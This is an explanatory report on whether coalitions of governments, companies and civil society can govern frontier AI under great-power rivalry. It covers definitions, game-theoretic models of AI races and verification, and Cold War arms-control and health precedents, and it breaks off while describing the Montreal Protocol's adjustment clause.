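# Whether governance of advanced AI by coalitions of many actors can work under great-power rivalry and domestic polarisation

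## What is governance by many actors, and what would count as its working?

On 9 November 2026, six governments, ten AI companies and four civil society organisations jointly signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They declared that no single state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

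Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part under agreed procedures. In *Multistakeholderism*, a review of research on the subject, Scholte (2020) finds scores of such bodies, in fields from logging and vaccines to conflict diamonds and the internet, most of them founded since the late 1990s. Whether this approach can work for advanced AI, while the United States and China compete and domestic politics is polarised, depends partly on what the term covers and on what "working" means.

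### What the term covers

*Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) gives the most exact definition. It requires at least two classes of actors, engaged in governing something they all regard as a public matter, with "polyarchic authority relations constituted by procedural rules". Polyarchy means that several actors share authority. They may hold similar powers, as voters do with one vote each, or different ones, as a legislature and a court do. The definition excludes strict hierarchy, because an actor who can only obey has no part in governing. It also excludes anarchy, because a common enterprise needs some rules that everyone in it accepts.

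One typology has four classes of actors: states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society. There are eleven possible combinations of two or more classes, and each can occur with either of two kinds of polyarchy, which makes 22 possible forms. So two bodies that call themselves multi-stakeholder may have very little in common, and the success of one is weak evidence about the other.

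Diplomats use a looser definition. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), which the UN Secretary-General set up, described internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", on shared principles, rules and procedures. According to CENTR's *What is Internet Governance?*, a UN review reaffirmed that definition in 2025. Most of the disagreement is about the phrase "in their respective roles". Under the working group's division, governments handle law, treaties and oversight; companies regulate themselves, do research and help draft laws; and civil society provides expertise, mobilises citizens and presses for accountability. A government can read this as permission to listen and then decide alone. The working group's 40 members met on an equal footing and in a personal capacity, although Raymond and DeNardis point out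 that most were senior government officials.

Multilateral governance is rule-making by states alone, usually with one vote or one veto each. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the standard definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles that apply to all of them alike. An intergovernmental body is still multilateral if companies and charities advise it, even at length. Scholte calls this the "ancillary" form and contrasts it with the "executive" form, in which the mixed body itself makes the decisions. ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names, is an example of the executive form.

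By that standard, most AI forums that call themselves multi-stakeholder are multilateral bodies that also consult other actors. Natorski studied several of them and found that states kept control of the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation. A mixed group of experts wrote a first draft of the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and intergovernmental committees then reworked and adopted it. States excluded civil society observers from negotiations on the most sensitive part of the Council of Europe's AI convention, at the request of the United States.

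A coalition of the willing is a group that goes ahead without waiting for universal agreement. The term describes how many actors join, whereas "multi-stakeholder" describes what kinds, so an arrangement can be both, as the Paris Declaration is.

### Three meanings of "non-partisan"

People who propose such bodies often want them to be non-partisan, a word with three easily confused meanings. Some bodies claim neutrality, with members who profess no political position and speak only from evidence or technical expertise. Others balance the parties, such as a commission that seats equal numbers from each side and expects them to argue as partisans. The third kind is a cross-party coalition, whose members work together on one question but remain opponents on most others. For example, a legislator worried about jobs and another worried about national security might both want outside audits of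 AI companies but agree on nothing else.

These arrangements fail in different ways. A neutral body needs both sides to believe it is neutral, and either side can stop believing without losing anything. A balanced commission can deadlock. A coalition of opponents needs little trust beyond its one issue, but it probably lasts only while party leaders keep that issue out of their main quarrel. The same is largely true between states, where the equivalents are a panel of scientists who represent no country, a committee with equal American and Chinese seats, and a narrow deal between governments that remain rivals.

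### The case for many actors

The argument from knowledge is unusually strong for AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) describes private corporations, more than states, as controlling the most advanced computing power, the frontier models and the direction of research. A government that writes rules without those companies may be regulating systems it has never examined. Scholte argues more generally that engineers, officials, activists and entrepreneurs each know things the others do not, and that pooling this knowledge should produce better rules. This is a good reason to obtain what the companies know, but a weaker reason to give them a vote, since a legislature could compel them to disclose it.

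Legitimacy is a separate argument for governance by many actors. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that rules set by a single actor lose public trust and so become less effective. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces the idea to internet governance, where the rules cut across national jurisdictions and no single electorate can authorise them. The same is true of frontier models, since people in dozens of countries use systems whose developers are subject to the law of one or two.

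Involving many actors may also improve compliance. Only a developer can build a shutdown mechanism into its own training runs, while only a government can protect an employee who reports that the mechanism is missing. If both must act, both should have agreed to do so, and people may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. This last claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Scholte surveyed more than 300 writings and found many studies of single institutions, but few systematic comparisons across fields and little large-sample data. The general claim that participation improves results therefore rests mostly on individual cases.

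### The standard objections

The most common worry is that companies will capture the process, and even supporters share it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls broad participation indispensable but warns that large technology firms can sway a process towards lenient rules. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* discusses the charge of "participation-washing", in which a process looks inclusive but the same actors still make the decisions. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, however, cautions against concluding that all such processes are captured because some are, and recommends judging each one on several separate criteria.

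Companies can also leave. *Multistakeholderism*, by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, stresses that corporations insist on voluntary participation and can withdraw whenever a project stops suiting them. This is a bigger problem for AI than for timber or coffee. A certification scheme can survive losing one logging company, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so each can win substantial concessions by threatening to leave.

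Unclear accountability is harder to repair. Voters can remove a government and shareholders can remove a board, but a mixed body answers to no single group, and no general rule settles who may speak for "civil society". People harmed by a decision may have no seat on the body and nobody to complain to. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* cites MOSIP, an open-source platform for digital identity systems, whose nominally multi-stakeholder community may lack the power to enforce protections against downstream harm.

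Finally, critics expect agreement on the lowest common denominator. Where everyone must consent, the participant who wants least decides how much the text contains. In February 2026, after a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI. It contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. The endorsers, however, were states and intergovernmental bodies. Requiring unanimity among parties who disagree dilutes the text, and it does so just as much in a purely multilateral forum.

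### Rivalry, polarisation and speed

Great-power rivalry makes each side consider what an agreement does for its opponent as well as for itself, and it makes promises hard to believe. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) starts from the premise that the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, though it also describes the two rivals as mutually dependent. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expected competition between leading firms, as well as between major powers, to work against global rules. The United States and China also have not agreed on who should take part in governance. According to Natorski, China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative treats states as the only proper actors in international cooperation on AI.

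Domestic polarisation divides a participant internally. Issue polarisation is disagreement between the parties' supporters over policy. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever their policies. It can defeat a proposal that both sides would accept on its merits, because of who else supports it or the words used to describe it.

American conduct at the AI summits roughly illustrates this. In 2023 the United States and China both supported the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. In February 2025, under a new president, the United States refused a statement in Paris that China and some 60 others endorsed. Natorski attributes the American and British refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". Vice-President JD Vance used the summit to reject what he regarded as ideological interference in AI, according to the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz's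 *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. But a British government spokesperson gave other reasons, complaining of too little practical clarity on global governance and too little attention to national security, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Partisan objections to the wording may therefore explain the American refusal but not the British one.

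The speed of AI development makes both pressures worse. Klein and Patrick judged in 2024 that treaties would be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term, because they take so long to negotiate and ratify. When capabilities change within months, a rival's estimate of who is ahead can be out of date before any inspector confirms it, and a brief lead can look more valuable than a lasting agreement. At home, an election can come after a commitment is signed but before it takes effect. Parties may also take fixed positions on a new question before there is much evidence.

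Fast change has nonetheless been one reason for including many actors. Scholte links the growth of mixed bodies in environmental and internet governance to problems that changed faster than intergovernmental diplomacy could handle. But treaties are slow to make, and a body that works faster than a treaty may still be much too slow for AI.

### Five tests

Whether governance by many actors works depends heavily on how success is measured. The Kimberley Process, in which governments, companies and campaigners try to keep conflict diamonds off the market, has "solved" its original problem but is sharply split internally, according to *Multi-stakeholderism*, published by TNI, a research and advocacy institute in Amsterdam. For AI governance, five tests distinguish an arrangement that changes what developers and governments do from one whose members only keep meeting.

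1. Participation: those who hold the capability take part. For frontier AI these are the companies that train the leading models and the governments with legal power over them, above all the American and Chinese ones. A long list of other signatories does not make up for their absence.

2. Specificity: the text requires something specific. A duty to report a serious incident within three days qualifies, because anyone can tell when a company has missed the deadline. A resolve to promote trustworthy AI does not.

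3. Verification: the other parties, or someone they trust, can check compliance. This needs access to information that companies guard as trade secrets and states guard as military ones.

4. Durability: the arrangement survives a crisis or a change of government. A commitment that depends on one leader's goodwill has not yet passed, however well it is going.

5. Timing: it acts before the harm. Rules that arrive after a disaster may prevent the next one, which is worth something, but for irreversible harms it is too late.

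An arrangement can do better on one test by doing worse on another. The New Delhi declaration included both the United States and China but required nothing concrete of either. The Paris Declaration contains firmer commitments, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Sceptics of many-actor governance think this trade-off is unavoidable, while its defenders reply that a small group with demanding commitments can add members over time.

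Durability and timing conflict in a different way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarises Chatham House's argument that states will coordinate in earnest only after an AI crisis has spread across borders, and even then only where they already have institutions to extend. If that is right, no global arrangement will pass the timing test for the first disaster. Preparation would still matter because, as Chatham House observes, crises tend to activate existing mechanisms rather than create new ones. In a crisis, governments may turn to a draft treaty or a working channel between experts that had looked useless for years.

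The tests also need to fit the function being performed. Klein and Patrick separate four functions of global AI governance: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. The specificity test matters less for a scientific panel, which can do its work without binding anyone, but a security agreement that nobody can check is close to worthless.

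Bilateral deals, national laws and companies' own safety policies face the same rivalry, elections and pace of change as coalitions do. A national law may be specific, and inspectors can enforce it at home, but it has little power over a developer abroad. A company can adopt a safety policy in a week and drop it just as quickly.

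## Why does rivalry make agreement hard, and when can rivals still agree?

Two governments that distrust each other may still agree to limit AI. Much depends on what each would do if it were certain the other would hold back. Some would race ahead anyway, while others would hold back too but doubt that their rival will. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as two different games.

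### Two games

Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint (accepting limits on frontier AI) and racing. The table ranks the outcomes for one state, with higher numbers better. The same ranking applies to its rival.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 2 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| This state restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |

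In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 points by racing and 2 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way, so both states race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 2 they would get if both held back. Trust does not help, since a state that fully believes its rival's promise to hold back still does better by breaking its own.

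In the assurance game, restraint is the best reply to restraint and racing is the best reply to racing. The right choice depends on p, the probability that the rival will hold back:

- Restraint brings 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p.
- Racing brings 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p.

Restraint is the better choice when 3p is greater than 1 + p, that is, when p is above one half. Talks that raise a government's estimate of p from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore change its decision, although they would not do so in the prisoner's dilemma.

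Rivals usually meet more than once, which makes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma easier. Suppose each side holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A state that keeps holding back gets a payoff of 2 each round, while one that races first gets 3 once and 1 in every round after that. A state therefore gains nothing by racing first if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

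But the threat behind this bargain is weak. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that endless punishment also hurts the states that impose it, so they will want to renegotiate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, adds that a long shared future makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach, because states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for a long time. With AI, there may also be no later round, because a state with a decisive lead doesn't need to fear retaliation.

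Two rivals can have different incentives to cooperate on different questions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game, and standard-setting as a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from a common choice. Washington and Beijing might therefore agree on how to report accidents long before they agree on limits to how powerful a model can be.

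### Which beliefs lead to which game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a pause would serve the interests of two states trying to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields. The answer depends mainly on how the harm from losing control of such a system compares with the benefit of winning the race safely. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

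A simplified calculation with that figure shows how the severity of a catastrophe affects the incentive to race. Two equally capable states compete, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If both hold back, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone always finishes first, but runs a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which both sides lose C. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.15C.

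If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 1), racing alone is worth 0.70, more than mutual restraint. Mutual racing is worth 0.275 and restraint alone −0.15, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a catastrophe is four times as bad (C = 4), racing alone is worth 0.25, mutual racing −0.175 and restraint alone −0.60. Mutual restraint is then worth more than racing alone, and the outcomes rank as they do in the assurance game. The ranking changes at about C = 2.3.

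The perceived probability matters just as much. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent would stay in the prisoner's dilemma unless it thought catastrophe was more than 49 times as bad as victory was good. Both governments also need to be afraid. If only one is, the other races whatever its rival does, and in this simple version the frightened government then does better by racing too.

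The full model of Roussel and colleagues also varies the leader's head start, the winner's advantage and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It has four possible results:

- Both race. This is most likely when the two are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear a catastrophe.
- Both would pause if each could trust the other, as in the assurance game.
- A frightened leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.
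- Both pause, because neither sees enough gain in racing to justify the danger.

A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain. So does moderate doubt about whether anyone can build the technology.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited now but growing, because expert statements, government actions and opinion polls suggest that more people fear losing control of AI. This evidence is indirect, because their result depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, and an open letter from scientists is a poor guide to that.

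It is also possible that neither side wants restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players earn 2 each per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 each if both develop it safely. Mutual safety becomes better for both only if the accumulated risk from unsafe play can exceed about 13 per cent. Even then, the unsafe choice earns more in any single round.

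A mistaken belief about the rival can also start a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that so far only Washington seems to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. It identifies three dangers for the United States in such a race: losing it, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and losing control of the AI. In an assurance game, an American government that wrongly assumed China was racing would start to race, which would give China a reason to do the same.

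### Relative gains

The calculations above assume that each state cares only about its own result. Realists, who see states as competing for security with no authority above them, think this assumption leaves out the main obstacle to agreement. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that theorists of international institutions were too hopeful because they misunderstood how the lack of a higher authority discourages cooperation. Realists hold that a state may reject a deal that benefits it because its rival would gain more.

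*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds this concern into the payoffs. A state's security equals its own capability minus r times its rival's, where r is a "rivalry coefficient". Applying the same subtraction to the assurance game lowers the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 3 − 3r, because the rival also gets 3. Racing alone is still worth 2, because the rival gets nothing. Once r exceeds one third, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Milder rivalry also makes restraint harder. At r = 0.2, a state must be more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint, up from 50 per cent without rivalry, for restraint to be the better choice.

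Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about a rival's gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. A government worries about those gains when the rival could use them against it. If that is right, the weight a government gives to a rival's gains can change, and anything that makes an AI lead harder to use as a weapon would make agreement easier.

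Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but found that they matter much less when more states compete. In a simple example, which is not Snidal's own model, two states can make a deal that gains each of them 3, and each values the deal at its own gain minus the average gain of its competitors. If there are only two states, the deal is worth 3 − 3 = 0 to each. If there are ten comparable states, only one of each partner's nine competitors gains from the deal, so it is worth 3 − 3/9, or about 2.7. A state that refuses such deals also falls behind those that make them.

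Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) continued the dispute in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments. Snidal answered with a further proof that does not rely on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

AI is close to the case where states' concern about relative gains, meaning who gains more, makes agreement hard. Roussel and colleagues model only two states because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated, and Snidal expected relative gains to matter where a few states are central. His finding that they matter less as the number of states grows applies to comparable competitors, so adding thirty small signatories would not ease a contest between two large states. The concern should be strongest over limits on capability, which directly affect who leads, and weaker over measures to prevent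 a loss of control, because losing control of AI would leave neither side ahead.

### Free-riding in larger coalitions

Larger agreements have a different weakness, which is that a state can stay outside and benefit without sharing the burden. Barrett models this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each state decides whether to sign, and the signatories then act for their joint benefit. The agreement must be self-enforcing, because no higher authority can make a state join.

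Suppose that, in a group of ten states, each state that holds back gives up 3.5 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to every state, including itself. A state that held back alone would lose 2.5 units overall, so none does. If three states signed an agreement to hold back, each would receive 3 units and give up 3.5, so they would not hold back either. With four signatories, each would receive 4 units and give up 3.5, a gain of 0.5.

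The coalition of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three give up restraint, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.5. If a fifth state joins, it gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 instead of the 4 it would get by staying outside.

| States that hold back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 4 = 26 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 10 × 6.5 = 65 |

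The stable agreement achieves a total gain of 26 out of a possible 65. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, so raising the cost brings in more members but reduces the possible gain. If restraint costs 9.5, all ten states join, but their total gain is only 5. If it costs 1.5, only two join, and the world gains 17 out of a possible 85. Barrett concludes that states are least able to sustain cooperation when they need it most.

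Other economists have found exceptions. Finus and McGinty (2015) show that differences between states can help an agreement, and Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, find that large coalitions are possible under other assumptions about costs. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, shows that a climate treaty may attract more members if it limits emissions but does not regulate investment in green technology. If a state stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Short agreements discourage investment, so states lose by staying out.

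Several of Barrett's assumptions fail for AI:

- The states are identical. In AI, four governments without the United States or China would restrain very little, whereas those two alone would restrain a great deal. In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain full cooperation. The small number that makes relative gains so troublesome therefore makes free-riding easier to overcome.
- Each state's restraint adds the same amount of benefit. A single state that builds an uncontrollable system could cancel the restraint of all the others.
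- Outsiders merely save themselves the cost. An outsider in AI might also gain a lead that threatens the members.
- Members cannot shut outsiders out of the benefits. They cannot do so with protection from a catastrophe, but they could withhold chips or market access. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free-riders from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.
- Everyone can see what everyone else does. In the model, a threat strong enough to stop members leaving also stops them cheating, because open cheating amounts to leaving. A state that trains a forbidden model in secret escapes that threat.

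### Races between several developers

Companies race as well as states, with several competing in each country. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a number of teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winning AI works safely equals the winner's chosen safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds another's success, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

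If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, every team chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1, which means full precautions. Suppose the maximum capability is 2, so that the greatest possible skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. Two teams at full enmity then take full precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero. With five such teams the risk is 60 per cent, and halving their enmity cuts it to 20 per cent. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the advantage of skipping a precaution stays the same.

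Information about capabilities can increase the danger. For the two teams at full enmity, the risk rises from zero to 33 per cent if each learns its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also learns the other's. A leader that can see a close rival behind it has a reason to drop precautions. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities as well as their own. Extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

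A pact between two governments that left five laboratories racing in each country would do little about the number of teams or their enmity, which is an argument for including companies in coalitions. But Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with no inspectors or penalties, and they suggest that teams could agree to be safer than they would be in that race. They also note that secrecy, which makes the race safer in their model, can obstruct the trust that such an agreement needs.

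### How verification changes the game

Verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first table, and inspectors have a 75 per cent chance of detecting a secret race early enough for the other side to start racing too. A state that cheats then gets 3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual restraint. The betrayed state averages 0.75 instead of 0. With these payoffs the states are in an assurance game, and restraint is the better choice for each if the chance that its rival will comply is more than one in three.

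Inspectors therefore do not need to catch every cheat. In this example, any detection rate above one half is enough if the warning comes in time. Mutual racing also remains stable, so verification makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one.

Gan (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a more detailed model of a pause between a leading and a following country. Both countries race without monitoring, but monitoring can allow both to hold back, provided that the amount needed to deter cheating does not burden either country more than cooperation benefits it.

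Such a pause becomes harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country breaks the agreement, the less time it needs to reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months. The agreement fails once this catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens in about month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until about month 32, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. The inputs are illustrative, so the direction of these effects matters more than the exact dates. The results still suggest that making inspection cheaper would help more than friendlier declarations, and that a pause of several years would need its terms renewed along the way.

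Fast detection is not enough if a state can win before anyone responds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore recommends judging an agreement by how much a state would improve its chance of winning by breaking it first. An agreement that relies only on checks could be unstable, because a state might suddenly abandon it. But if the checks are almost immediate, a state that cheated would have to gain a decisive advantage within hours.

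*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why inspectors could check limits on AI much more easily before a dangerous model exists than after. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and most such computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which inspectors could find and monitor. But governments may refuse to open military sites, and smuggled chips leave few records. Once a dangerous model exists, a few chips can run it, anyone can copy its files, and a state that has deleted every copy may be unable to prove it. States therefore have a strong reason to agree on limits before anyone trains such a model.

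Inspection can also threaten the state that accepts it. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. Gan's model leaves out this risk, so the drawbacks of monitoring are probably greater than in the model. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests another danger, that inspectors might reveal how close the rivals are in the race.

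A state with a large enough lead might try to do without its rival's consent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that cooperation may be unnecessary if strict export controls and very strong security preserve the American lead. Gan's results suggest that relying on a lead instead of an agreement is risky, because a leader that slows down for safety has only a limited time before its rival catches up, and the rival has made no commitments.

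Third parties may be able to make openness less risky for rivals. *Brokerage in the Black Box* proposes that technically capable middle powers, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, could certify AI systems and mediate when the United States and China cannot check each other. An outside inspector could report whether each side had kept to a limit without revealing what else it saw, but both rivals would still have to let it in.

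## What have rival powers managed to agree on before?

The United States and the Soviet Union reached several lasting agreements during the Cold War, while preparing for nuclear war with each other. Other attempts failed, one of them after both countries had signed. Most of the agreements that lasted dealt with a danger both sides faced, or limited conduct that each could observe without inspecting the other's secret sites.

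### Disease and nuclear accidents

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox. The WHO agreed, but the programme had little money and few staff while the organisation concentrated on an American-backed campaign against malaria (Manela, 2010, *A Pox on Your Narrative*). President Johnson, whose war in Vietnam was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, endorsed the smallpox programme in 1965. A properly funded campaign began in 1967, when the disease still killed about two million people a year. It ended smallpox in 1977, and the WHO certified the result in 1980.

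Both superpowers had selfish reasons to take part in smallpox eradication. According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, the Soviet Union wanted to stop hundreds of imported cases a year and show off its success in disease control. The United States was spending $15–20 million a year on smallpox control at home, so the $32 million it spent on the global campaign equalled about two years of domestic spending. The Soviet Union supplied 1.4 billion doses of vaccine. When some proved ineffective, the campaign's American director, Donald Henderson, resolved the problem quietly with Soviet colleagues. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) nevertheless describes intense diplomatic negotiations over the programme in its first decade.

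Governments moved much faster after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities announced the accident only on 28 April, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Government experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect a month later. It requires a state to tell others at once about an accident that may send dangerous radiation across a border, and to say when, where and how it happened.

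The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines for such reports, which the IAEA had published in January 1985. This fits Chatham House's observation that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms. The duty also placed little burden on states. It restricted no reactor, let each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and let the state where an accident happened make the first judgement of how serious it was. The convention, which came too late to help people near Chernobyl, is the clearest precedent for a channel through which governments report AI incidents to one another.

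### Antarctica and nuclear weapons

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and neither superpower recognised the claims. Beck's *Fifty years on* attributes the treaty largely to fear, arguing that governments cared more about denying a rival the chance to put weapons in Antarctica than about putting their own there. The treaty bans military activity and nuclear explosions there, allows unrestricted inspection, and suspends the territorial disputes without settling them.

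President Eisenhower issued the invitations to negotiate the Antarctic Treaty in May 1958, although his military chiefs had objected to including the Soviet Union, as Berkman recounts in a companion essay. Diplomats then held sixty secret meetings before the final conference, which took six weeks. The timing was lucky, because five months later the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed.

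The same incident helped wreck the talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union had first proposed an end to testing in May 1955, and in the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), their report concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites.

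American officials at first asked for about 20 inspections a year and later treated 8 to 10 as enough, while Kennedy was willing to consider five. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three at most. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was, which is the danger of openness that Coe and Vaynman describe.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even that offer and accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which needed no inspectors. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and had a text by 25 July, but the United States had already suggested a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union became willing after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments and secret messages between their leaders had improved relations.

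Kennedy also had to win over opponents at home. He treated the treaty as a bipartisan matter and lobbied doubtful Republicans, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. In *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Kimball and Boese (2003) report that he won the military chiefs' support by promising extensive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The arms race continued, with three more decades of underground tests. Kimball and Boese add that by removing the most visible harm of testing, the treaty also reduced public pressure for a complete ban.

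In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed mainly to restrain other countries. *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, an article on the negotiations, recounts that a disarmament committee of eighteen nations worked on the treaty from July 1965 to April 1968, and that the two superpowers then presented a joint draft to the UN. They signed it on 1 July, along with Britain and more than 50 other countries. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate on disarmament.

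American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. Only five more have built them since, and South Africa later gave its weapons up, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), which adds that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's contribution is debatable. Coe and Vaynman think it was substantial. They argue that the superpowers acted as a cartel and jointly coerced states that held out, which was feasible because most states complied willingly. The historian Leopoldo Nuti argues in a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF that Coe and Vaynman underrate other influences, such as Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

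If the cartel explanation is right, Washington and Beijing might find it easier to keep dangerous AI from third parties than to limit themselves. Such a bargain needs many members but gives them unequal rights. It also depends on continued cooperation between the leading powers, which their rivalry is now eroding, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*.

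### The ozone treaty and its adjustment clause

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for rules that keep up with new evidence. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna with no limits on CFCs. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months later. Formal talks on limits began in December 1986 and ended on 16 September 1987 with an agreement to halve the use of CFCs by 1999. To accommodate the Soviet Union, negotiators let it finish factories already in its five-year plan.

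Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, but the treaty contained a method for going further. Under its adjustment clause, the parties can change the timetable for any gas already on the treaty's list:

- They first try to reach consensus.
- If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing and industrialised countries.
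- The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice. No parliament needs to ratify it.

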